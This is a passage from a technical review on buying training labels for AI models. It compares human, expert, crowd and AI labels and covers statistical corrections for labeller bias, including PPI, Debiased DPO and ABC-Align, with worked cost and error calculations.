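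Another approach is to have a model look for mistakes in existing labels. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label six datasets, then asked a critic, either GPT-4o again or another model, to estimate the chance that each label was wrong. People review the labels the critic rates most likely to be wrong. The ideal human budget, meaning the share of labels people review, equals the AI's error rate, because a perfect critic would send people exactly the wrong labels. With that budget, the share of reviews that uncover a mistake is also the share of all mistakes found. The table gives this share, calculated from the false alarms the paper reports.

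| Task | GPT-4o's error rate (ideal budget) | Found by random review | Found with GPT-4o as critic | Found with the best other critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday images (CIFAR10) | 11.5% | 16% | 51% | 53% |
| Clothing images | 21.8% | 25% | 51% | 53% |
| Car models | 9.6% | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 18% | 48% | 49% |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 34% | 39% | 53% |
| Questions on medical scans | 30.2% | 30% | 57% | 60% |

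Critics usually found about half of the mistakes, well above chance. The exception was GPT-4o, which did little better than picking at random when checking its own labels for irony. A model that misses the irony in a tweet is likely to miss it again when checking the label. Another critic did much better, but Lin and colleagues identified the best critic only after seeing the results. For a new task, they suggest testing several models on a small human-labelled set, then using the most accurate as labeller and the second most accurate as critic.

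The remaining label errors did limited harm in training. Lin and colleagues trained small classifiers on the partly corrected labels, and these scored 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points below classifiers trained entirely on human labels. With AI labels alone, the gap was 2.9 to 10.2 points. The partly corrected labels did this well only with a training formula that can give human labels more weight than unreviewed AI labels, as repeating human labels did in RLTHF. Ordinary training on the partly corrected labels left gaps of 1.0 to 6.0 points.

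Adding a 10% buffer to the ideal budget nearly closed the remaining gap on four of the six datasets and narrowed it on the other two. Removing every mistake was much harder, and on most datasets it would have meant reviewing everything. ACT does not guarantee a limit on how many mistakes remain. To work out the ideal budget, a buyer also needs a random human-labelled sample to estimate the AI's error rate.

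### From accurate labels to a good model

All these tests used items with an accepted answer. Preference pairs are harder because experts disagree with each other, and the guarantee counts any departure from the expert's choice as an error. In OpenAI's summarisation data, two labellers disagreed on about 28% of pairs. At that rate, if a second trained person replaced the AI, the buyer could leave only about 18% of pairs to that person before disagreements reached 5% of the dataset, unless the person could tell which pairs the expert would judge the same way. For preferences, a buyer would have to accept a higher limit or use the majority verdict of several experts as the reference.

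A low error rate also doesn't show which errors remain. All of them could favour padded answers, for example, and training can greatly amplify even a small bias of that kind. PAC labelling limits only the number of wrong labels, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the resulting dataset will behave well.

PAC labelling's guarantee covers only the dataset from which the experts drew their sample. HyPAC's guarantee also covers future items, but only if they come from the same source as the sample. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when this condition is broken by altering the brightness of photographs. Errors stayed below 5%, but the saving fell from 41% to 21% as the distortion grew. This result is reassuring for one kind of change in one kind of image, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot whose users start asking different questions. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized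 Expert Review* deals with changing data by having experts check random items throughout the work.

Sometimes it isn't necessary to have an accurate label on every item. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) used labels to decide when testers could stop looking for new kinds of failure. Testing took an average of 3,297 true labels with PAC labelling, more than the 3,045 needed when all labels were perfect. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample of human labels to correct an estimate instead of individual labels, needed 896.

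### Choosing preference pairs for what they teach

A developer who cares mainly about the finished model could instead use active learning, which means buying labels for the pairs that will teach the model most. This suits preference data because, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out, extra responses are cheap to generate while human labels are expensive. Eight responses to one prompt give 28 possible pairs, and the developer might pay to label only one or two.

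Researchers disagree about which pairs those should be. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports its best results on small budgets from a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records and so favours close contests whose outcome is hard to predict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and reports matching or beating fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

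The two findings are at least partly compatible. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos wanted to learn how responses rank, and close pairs give the most information about that. But people also judge close pairs least consistently, and a model may learn more from a pair with one clearly good answer and one bad one. Liu and colleagues caution that many selection methods rely on a simplified approximation of the reward model, and that nobody has fully tested how well it works for large neural networks.

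Random selection has sometimes done as well as uncertainty-based selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared the two in online DPO, where the model being trained keeps generating new responses for labelling, and found that random selection was hard to beat on the same labelling budget. An AI judge supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how either method performs when human labellers are inconsistent. Random pairs may work well in this setting because the current model generates them, so they already show its faults.

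Active selection can do worse than choosing pairs at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested it with simulated preferences on 12 control tasks, such as moving a pen with a robot hand. When pairs were selected by how much predictions disagreed, the paper's own method scored lower overall than it did with random pairs, largely because it failed badly on two tasks. A developer can't tell beforehand whether a new task will cause the same failure, so any claimed saving from active selection needs a comparison with random pairs at the same budget.

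## Dividing a fixed budget between many cheap labels and few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few careful human labels, many AI labels or some of each. If the AI's errors are random, a short calculation gives the price at which both kinds are equally good value, whatever the budget. If the errors are systematic, the better choice depends on the budget, and AI labels tend to be better value when it is small and careful human labels when it is large.

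### What a label with random errors is worth

Suppose two responses are close in quality, so that a careful labeller picks A with probability 1/2 + d, where d is small. A cheaper labeller judges in the same way but records the wrong choice with probability e, at random. This labeller picks A with probability

(1/2 + d)(1 − e) + (1/2 − d)e = 1/2 + d(1 − 2e)

The errors shrink A's lead from d to d(1 − 2e). They hardly change the scatter between labels, because both labellers' choices are already almost as unpredictable as coin tosses. The average of n such labels has a typical error of about 1/(2√n), so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. In general, a noisy label carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as a correct one.

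If the labeller is wrong 25% of the time, each label is worth 0.5², or a quarter, of a correct one, so four are needed to match one correct label. At a 21% error rate, the fraction is 0.58², or about a third, so three are enough. GPT-4o's error rates in the RLTHF experiment were close to these two figures.

A noisy label with error rate e is worth buying if it costs less than (1 − 2e)² times the price of a correct one. In its RLAIF experiment, Google estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. At that human price, an AI label with a 25% error rate would be worth up to $0.17, and one with a 21% error rate up to $0.23. At $0.06 a label, the AI would have to be wrong on about 35% of pairs before human labels became better value, or 44% if the human labels came from physicians paid $4 a pair.

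Human labels contain random errors too, which strengthens the case for AI labels. If people err on 17% of pairs and the AI on 25%, one human label provides as much information as (0.66/0.5)², or about 1.7, AI labels. The case for careful labels is stronger when one response is clearly better. If a careful labeller would pick response A 88% of the time, it takes about eight labels with a 25% error rate to measure the preference for A as precisely as one careful label.

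### How systematic error breaks the calculation

Squaring 1 − 2e removes its sign, so the result doesn't show whether the labels are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose an AI mislabels 25% of pairs overall, but 60% of those where the worse response is longer. For these pairs 1 − 2e is −0.2, and each label counts as 0.04 of a correct one under the formula. The labels do carry that much information, but a reward model trained to match them learns the opposite of what people want on these pairs.

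A smaller bias also limits how accurate cheap labels can be. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer answers with headings, and the true figure is near 50%. The AI's labels put it five points too high, however many the developer buys. The average squared error of the estimate is the squared bias plus 1/(4n), where n is the number of labels, and only the second part shrinks as n grows. At Google's prices, the typical errors would be as follows.

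| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6.70 | 10 | 16 points | 112 | 7 points |
| $67 | 100 | 5 points | 1,117 | 5 points |
| $670 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 11,167 | 5 points |
| $6,700 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 111,667 | 5 points |

With a budget of $6.70, the AI labels are a much better purchase than the human labels. At $67 the two are about equal, and beyond that, buying more AI labels brings almost no improvement.

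### Mallen and Belrose's three regimes

A similar crossover appears when a model trains on both kinds of label. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) turned standard language tests into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given answer about a passage or a social situation is right. Half the correct responses were "yes", so guessing would score 50%. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a good label, taken from the test's own answers, and $0.10 for a weak label from Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a very small model.

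They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the weak labels until its performance on held-out examples stopped improving, then trained it on a separate set of good labels. The good labels came last so that they could correct habits the model had picked up from the weak ones. The held-out examples counted towards the budget.

For each budget, Mallen and Belrose report the best accuracy, averaged over three tasks, and the share of labels that were weak. The label counts in the table follow from those shares and the prices.

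| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak labels | Good labels | Share of money spent on good labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 | 0 | 0% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 1,220 | about 135 | 53% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 420 | about 980 | 96% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0 | about 4,100 | 100% |

The average label costs 0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $1, or $0.19, so a $257 budget buys about 1,350 labels. The weak ones cost $122 in total and the good ones $135, so good labels can take more than half the budget even when nine-tenths of the labels are weak. The published share is rounded, so the number of good labels could be between about 90 and 165.

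Mallen and Belrose call the smallest budgets "quantity-dominant". With $65, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training, and the model learns more from ten weak labels than from one good one. In the "mixed" regime, around $257, the developer can buy enough weak labels for the model to learn most of what it can from them, and the rest of the money is better spent on good labels. In the "quality-dominant" regime, which they place at about $1,024 and above, good labels alone are enough to train the model nearly to its limit. The 30% share of weak labels at $1,025 hardly contradicts this, because those labels account for only 4% of the spending.

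Showing the model two weakly labelled examples before each question raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%, almost as much as quadrupling the budget, which gave 77% without the examples. The price of weak labels also affected the results. When they cost half as much as good ones, training on weak labels and then good ones reached only 63% at $257, and at $1,025 accuracy was highest with no weak labels.

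### Larger models needed fewer good labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the test on MMLU's exam questions with three models of different capability. The weak labels came from an older OpenAI model and were right 70.2% of the time. Training on 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but it brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts.

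Labels that are right 70.2% of the time are each worth 16% of a good label under the random-error formula, so they should always be the better purchase at a tenth of the price. But they were never the better purchase for GPT-4o mini, probably because the model could already answer the questions and needed only a few examples to show it what was wanted. The formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every label adds the same kind of information and that training always needs more of it.

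Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that this is limited evidence about the effect of model size. OpenAI's service may train models differently, and GPT-4o mini had already received further training that could make exam questions easy for it. Still, the direction of the result is plausible and suggests that the mixed regime moves to smaller budgets as models improve.

They also tried using the good labels on the examples the model was least certain about after its weak training. Accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at $257, but did not improve at $65, $1,025 or $4,097. Results varied by one or two points between training runs, so the gain at $257 could be chance. The developer also has to wait for the weak training to finish before ordering any good labels.

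The dollar thresholds don't transfer to other projects because the prices are invented. The budgets also exclude the correct labels used to train the weak labeller, up to 8,000 per task. At $1 each, 8,000 labels would cost $8,000, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. All the tasks had a right answer and only two possible labels, so teaching a model to write good responses may need a different mix of cheap and good labels.

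### Preference data at realistic prices

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI preference data at equal cost. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowd workers. For the synthetic data, one open model wrote the conversations and two responses to each, and a larger one judged every pair 32 times in random order. The majority judgement became the label. This cost about $0.01 a pair for helpful dialogue and $0.02 for summaries. They trained three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to imitate the preferred responses and then trained them on the pairs with DPO.

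For $400, a developer could get about 39,000 synthetic dialogue pairs or 307 human ones. Up to $1,000, no human dataset beat the synthetic data. But most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, and adding more helped little or even did harm. At $13,000, the human dataset HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models, though for summaries human data never caught up.

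This difference can't be attributed entirely to the labels, because the responses also came from different sources. The human summarisation data contains summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project. A model that imitated the preferred ones perfectly would roughly tie with the test's reference summaries, which came from the same collection. DPO can improve a model beyond imitation, but Llama's win rate against those references was only 59% with the human data, compared with 72% with synthetic data. Newer responses may have mattered more than AI judgement. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that training on a strong model's responses could work better than training on its preferences.

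Small human datasets could make a model worse. Qwen's win rate on summaries was 41% before training. It fell to 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and recovered only with about 6,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little training disrupted an ability the model already had.

All the win rates come from an LLM judge. On summaries, two of the researchers agreed on only 60% of 50 test comparisons, so small differences in win rate on that task are weak evidence. The price of human labels is also uncertain, but halving it would not close such a large gap.

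Banerjee and colleagues also tested mixtures of the two sources at $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of the money on human data. The mixtures usually did worse than the better source alone, and they recommend choosing one source. This seems too strong as a general rule, because they tested mixtures only at a budget large enough to buy about 10,000 human pairs. Mallen and Belrose trained their model on the good labels last, and their results also suggest that mixing helps least when good labels are plentiful.

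The hate-speech experiment is a cleaner test because crowd workers and GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* trained four small classifiers on each set of labels. With 3,800 labels from each source, the classifiers did about as well with GPT-5.2's labels as with the crowd's, or slightly better. Three of the four did better with about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, than with the crowd labels, which cost $316. The fourth did better with the crowd labels, and adding more GPT-5.2 labels made it worse.

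The extra labels could not remove GPT-5.2's systematic errors. It labelled comments about border control as hostile to immigrants 49 percentage points more often than people did. A better prompt removed some errors on other topics. Asking separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively cut the excess on welfare and economic competition from 28.7 points to 0.7. A developer who finds a consistent error should therefore try rewriting the instructions before paying for more labels of either kind.

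### When a few human examples are worth thousands of synthetic ones

On tasks with checkable answers, the first few human examples can be unusually valuable. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) studied fact-checking and question answering on eight datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of human examples and synthetic ones written and labelled by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. On most datasets, including just 125 human examples among 5,000 gave a reliable improvement.

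Ashok and May estimated an exchange rate between human and synthetic examples by fitting a curve to performance at different amounts of synthetic data. They then added 200 human examples and used the curve to work out how many extra synthetic examples would have given the same gain. The table shows the median estimate for four datasets and the resulting break-even price.

| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones | Human example is better value if it costs less than |
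|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 237 | 1 synthetic example |
| ROPES (question answering) | 6,006 | 30 synthetic examples |
| WANLI (whether one text supports another) | 16,905 | 85 synthetic examples |
| FairyTaleQA (questions on stories) | 36,901 | 185 synthetic examples |

Random label errors can't easily explain rates of 85 or 185 to one, since the formula gives only four to one when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Synthetic examples also differed consistently from human ones, for instance by copying more wording from the source text and having longer questions. Human examples can teach a model what such synthetic data leaves out.

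The larger rates come from extrapolating a curve a long way, and Ashok and May advise against taking them literally. The test questions also came from people, which could favour human training examples, although human data still helped when the training and test examples came from different datasets. At the preference experiment's price ratio of about 130 to one, human examples would be better value on FairyTaleQA but not on the other three datasets. A developer therefore needs a small trial on their own task to know whether human examples are worth the price.

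### Google's expert labels for advertising safety

In the company report *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe how Google's advertising division trained two models to recognise ads that break its rules. They report that the larger model did better when trained on fewer than 500 expert-labelled examples than on about 100,000 crowd labels, but the smaller model did not.

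A language model first uses a written description to label a large collection of ads, for example as clickbait or harmless. A program then groups similar ads within each category. Where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one, the program selects pairs of very similar ads with different labels, since the model has probably mislabelled at least one ad in each pair. If there are too many pairs for the experts to label, it prioritises those that represent more of the collection. Google uses some of the experts' labels for training and the rest for testing. The updated model then starts the next round.

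The project measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when one label is rare. If two people each call 5% of ads clickbait at random, they agree on 90.5% of all the ads. If they instead agreed on 95%, kappa would be only 0.47. The table compares agreement on an easier and a harder task.

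| Agreement (kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained on crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained on expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

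The models were Gemini Nano-1 and Nano-2. The smaller one did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels, and the larger one did much better with the expert labels. This fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that more capable models need fewer good labels, though two small models are too few to establish a trend. Even the best result was well below the experts' agreement with each other, and further rounds had stopped helping.

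The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the experts, because the expert set also contained different ads from the crowd set. About 40% of the expert set broke the rules, compared with about 5% of the crowd set, and the selection had concentrated on borderline cases. Having crowd workers label the same ads would have been a useful comparison. Crowd workers are also most likely to mislabel borderline ads, so they may have agreed with experts more often on ordinary ones.

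In Krause and Chang's experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8. However, the larger model also improved on the harder task, where the experts' kappa was only 0.78. The threshold is best read as a warning that expertise helps little if the experts apply different standards.

The figure of under 500 also leaves out the test labels. The easier task used about 400 expert-labelled ads for training and 250 for testing, and the harder task used 250 for training and 150 for testing. If two experts judged every ad, the easier task took about 1,300 judgements. The report gives no prices, but crowd workers in the hate-speech experiment cost $0.083 per label. At that rate, 100,000 labels would cost $8,300, so the experts would be cheaper if each judgement cost less than about $6.40.

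In the published experiments, the training set shrank by a factor of roughly 200 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in its products, and the report gives no detailed results for those models.

### Cheaper kinds of human judgement

People can also give cheaper labels by answering easier questions. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a case where two AI models have each estimated a score for every item. A person can say which estimate is closer to the truth for a low price, or provide the true score for a higher one. The aim is to estimate a statistic, such as how strongly two features of a text are related, rather than to train a model.

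Dong and colleagues prove that some true scores are needed whenever they contain information that the comparisons lack. If two AI models estimate 14 and 16, a person will choose 16 as the closer estimate whether the true score is 15.5 or 20, so comparisons alone can't show when both models score too low.

Whether to buy comparisons as well depends on their price. When the buyer picks items at random, the best plan includes some comparisons if

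price of a true score / price of a comparison > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃)

Here e₁ measures the information available with the true score, e₂ with the comparison, and e₃ with only the free AI estimates. If a true score adds ten units of information and a comparison adds two, comparisons are worth including once a true score costs more than five times as much as a comparison.

The researchers tested their method, which also chooses the items to label, on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. They wanted to measure how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think". The method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true scores, and the intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. But the researchers calculated the cheap comparisons from the known scores instead of having people make them, so the comparisons contained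 no mistakes. The method also needed 1,000 items with true scores to plan the spending, and the budget did not include these.

A similar choice arises when experts grade a response on several criteria. An overall score is quicker to give than separate scores, but Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026) show in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* that it must be very cheap to be useful to a developer who wants to predict every criterion. In their model, the overall score is a weighted average of the separate scores. With five equally weighted criteria and equally noisy labels, overall scores are worth buying only if a full set of five separate scores costs more than 25 times as much as one overall score.

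In this example, overall scores could cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by at most a fifth, even if they were free, because the developer would still need detailed scores to tell the criteria apart. If the weights are unknown and the model predicts scores from ten features of each response, the required price ratio rises to about 42 and the maximum saving falls to 12%. These results come from a simple linear model and simulated data. They don't apply to a developer who only needs to know which response is better overall.

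A developer may not need to find the exact best split of a budget. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examined how to divide a budget between example answers for a model to imitate and data for the preference or reinforcement learning that follows. Many splits came within 2–10% of the best result. The range of such splits was wider for larger models, and small models predicted it reliably, so a developer could try several splits on a small model before placing a large order for data. Using a small model to choose between weak and good labels is riskier, because in Mallen and Belrose's tests the best mix shifted towards good labels as models became more capable.

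## Correcting a large AI-labelled set with a small human sample

A developer can use a small set of human labels to measure and subtract the bias in a large AI-labelled set, which adding more labels from the same AI would not remove. People label a small random sample of the items the AI has labelled. The average difference between the AI and human labels on that sample shows how far off the AI is, and the developer corrects the result from the large set by that amount. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and showed that it yields valid confidence intervals whatever model supplies the predictions. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula.

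### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. An LLM judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks the new model's response in 62% of them. People and the judge then each compare another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source.

| | People prefer new | People prefer old |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers new | 176 | 64 |
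| Judge prefers old | 36 | 124 |

On these 400 pairs, the judge picks the new model 60% of the time and people pick it 53%, so the judge overstates the win rate by about 7 points. Subtracting 7 from 62 gives a corrected win rate of 55%.

The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is no more precise than one based on the 400 human labels alone. With only those labels, the developer would have estimated 53% with a typical error of 2.5 points. The corrected estimate has the same typical error because people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the pairs, which makes the 7-point difference about as uncertain as the 53%.

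*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by applying only part of the correction:

estimate = H_sample + λ × (A_large − A_sample)

H_sample is the human average on the sample, and A_sample and A_large are the AI's averages on the sample and the large set. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the formula to evaluation, notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the AI is biased. This is because the two AI averages differ only by chance, so the difference in brackets is zero on average.

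In the example, the best λ is about 0.5. The estimate becomes 53 + 0.5 × (62 − 60), or 54%, and its typical error falls to 2.2 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 525 of them, so the 10,000 AI labels replace about 125 human labels.

### Putting the correction into training

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the loss that DPO minimises. Their method, Debiased DPO, uses

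loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ · [ ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label) ]

The first sum covers the N pairs with AI labels, and the second covers the n pairs that people have also labelled. ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair. The bracketed term is zero when the person and the AI chose the same response, and otherwise pushes the model away from the AI's choice.

That push can be strong. In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a very similar loss for image generators and show that it amounts to changing the target label on each pair. Normally the target is 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. If people label one pair in five, and the AI labels a pair 1 but a person labels it 0, the new target is 1 + 5 × (0 − 1), or −4. The difference is multiplied by five because each AI mistake in the sample represents about five in the whole dataset. A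 careless human label is magnified in the same way. These errors cancel out on average, but they make training noisier.

The weight wᵢ matters when the human-labelled responses came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. If people labelled an older model's short, plain answers while the AI labelled a newer model's heavily formatted ones, the AI judge's preference for formatting would hardly show up in the human sample, and the correction would be too small. For each pair, wᵢ is the probability that the newer model would write those two responses, divided by the probability that the older model would. Human-labelled pairs that resemble the newer model's output therefore count for more.

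These weights can become extreme with long responses. If the newer model were 5% more likely to write each word, a pair totalling 200 words would get a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a few pairs could determine the whole correction. The theory behind Debiased DPO assumes that the ratios are bounded. A developer can avoid the problem by having people label a random part of the AI-labelled set, which makes every weight 1. Xia and colleagues did this in their experiments, so their results don't show how well reweighting works.

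Three tests used preference datasets with 40% of the labels reversed at random, to imitate a poor AI labeller, and then the correct label restored on a random 20% of pairs. In a fourth test, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, labelled the pairs, and a larger one, Qwen3-30B, stood in for the human labeller. The two agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The models being trained had 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

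| Test | Before preference training | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The film-review figures show how often a sentiment classifier scored the trained model's text above the starting model's. The other figures are win rates judged by GPT-4o-mini, except in the last row, where Qwen3-30B was the judge. Debiased DPO closed 77% to 92% of the gap in results between mixed and fully correct labels when the label errors were random reversals, and 60% when they came from a real model.

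The first three tests provide little evidence about systematic error, because reversing labels at random doesn't bias them towards any kind of response. Xia and colleagues also omit an important comparison with a model trained on only the correct 20% of the labels. By the earlier calculation for random errors, a label that is wrong 40% of the time carries only 4% as much information as a correct one, so the correct fifth of the data would hold about six times as much information as the rest.

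Results from a companion method based on IPO are another hint that most of the improvement came from the human labels. On summaries, the correction raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, and giving the human labels extra weight raised it to 77.6%. The "human" labels in that test came from Qwen3-1.7B, the poor labeller in the last row of the table.

### How far a human sample can stretch

Adding AI labels makes the AI's average more exact, but the gap between the AI and people is still measured on only n pairs. This limits every correction that allows no bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the limit for training. Each label produces a training signal, which is the adjustment it would make to the model. Let ρ be the correlation between the signals from human and AI labels on the same pairs, and σ² the variance of the human signals. With human labels alone, the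 average signal has variance σ²/n. With unlimited AI labels and the best λ, the variance is

σ²(1 − ρ²) / n

This is the variance that n/(1 − ρ²) human labels would give, so the n human labels can't be worth more than that.

| ρ | Agreement between AI and human labels | Most that 1,000 human labels can be worth | Largest saving in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,333 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1,961 | 49% |
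| 0.9 | 95% | 5,263 | 81% |

The agreement rates apply to estimating a win rate near 50%, where ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. They should also be roughly right early in preference training, before the model has learned to favour either response.

Only the upper rows are realistic for preferences. Two people who agree on 72% of pairs have a ρ of 0.44, so even replacing the AI's labels with unlimited labels from a second person would make 1,000 human labels worth only about 1,240. If each person picks the better response 83% of the time, a judge that always picked it would have a ρ of 0.66 and raise the value to about 1,770. The correction compares the judge with individual human labels, so it treats a disagreement the same way whether the judge or the person is wrong. Using the majority label from several people for each sampled pair would raise ρ but require more human labels.

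The same arithmetic suggests that Xia and colleagues might have done just as well by training on the human labels alone. Reversing 40% of labels gives a ρ of 0.2, and at that level unlimited AI labels can add at most 4% to the value of the human ones. Debiased DPO also applies the whole correction, as if λ were 1. For evenly split labels, this beats human labels alone only if the AI and people disagree on fewer than 25% of pairs, and they disagreed on about 40% in all four tests. The advantage over mixing the labels may therefore have come mainly from stopping the wrong labels from outweighing the right ones.

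### A judge no better than the model it judges

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a stricter limit for evaluation. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, correcting its verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The limit assumes that the correction must remove all bias. Mani and colleagues note that it is optimistic because it assumes the developer knows the best λ exactly. Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice.

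A simple example shows where a factor of two can come from. Suppose the model and the judge each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and the judge marks the model's answer wrong whenever its own answer differs. In the best case, they never make the same mistake, so they disagree on 20% of the questions. The judge then catches every error but also marks an equal number of correct answers wrong, and only human labels can separate the two groups. Here ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 human labels used without the judge. This figure approaches 2 as both accuracies approach 100%, and any shared mistakes lower it.

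This limit does not apply when the judge is clearly better than the model. If the judge were right 99% of the time and the model still 90%, again with no shared mistakes, each human label would be worth almost ten. The limit therefore matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any judge available. It applies less directly to preference labels, since a judge may recognise the better of two answers even if it could not write either.

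With very few human labels, a correction can even do worse than ignoring the AI. *PPI++* claims intervals that "always improve" on those from human labels alone, but Mani and colleagues show that this holds only for large samples. The method has to estimate λ from the human sample, and a small sample can give a poor value. For normally distributed scores and unlimited AI labels, the correction helps only if

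ρ > 1 / √(n − 2)

The correlation must exceed 0.24 with 20 human labels and 0.10 with 100. A safer version, called cross-fitting, splits the sample in two, estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Its thresholds are higher, at 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 100. If the AI's labels are pure noise, cross-fitting increases the variance by about 11% with 20 human labels and 2% with 100.

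Mani and colleagues checked this on predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, whose correlation with the true labels was 0.81. Even with predictions this good, cross-fitting reduced the error only with at least 20 true labels. The simpler version helped from about 10, but its confidence intervals were too narrow. With 20 labels, they contained the true value only 87% of the time. These problems shrink quickly as the sample grows, and they matter little for a developer with several hundred human labels and a reasonable judge, although the gain may still be small.

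### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

The limit of n/(1 − ρ²) comes from refusing all bias. An AI whose bias is small has to be treated with the same suspicion as one whose bias is large. Frankel and colleagues relax this in ABC-Align, where ABC stands for adaptive bias control. They average the training signals in the same three ways as before and combine them as

a × H_sample + b × A_large + (1 − a − b) × A_sample

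With a = 1, this is the unbiased correction, and b plays the part of λ. Lowering a leaves a share 1 − a of the AI's bias in the result, but relies less on the noisy human sample. With unlimited AI labels, the value of a that minimises the average squared error is

a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the AI's bias, and S = σ²(1 − ρ²) is the part of the human signal's variance that the AI's labels can't predict. The table uses B² = 0.01 and S = 1.

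| Human labels (n) | a* | Squared error at a* | Unbiased correction (a = 1) | AI labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.0091 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With 10 human labels, the best mixture is almost entirely AI labels, and using the unbiased mixture instead would make the error eleven times as large. With 1,000 human labels, the AI's bias is the bigger problem, so the best mixture is close to the unbiased one.

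In practice nobody knows B in advance. Ten human labels are too few to detect a bias of 0.1, because their average is typically off by 0.3, so a method that has to estimate a* will do worse than the table shows. Mani and colleagues mention earlier work on mixing biased and unbiased estimates, which found that such methods do poorly when the bias is around 1/√n. In this example that happens at n = 100, where the choice of a is most finely balanced. ABC-Align adjusts a and b throughout training, using estimates from each batch of data.

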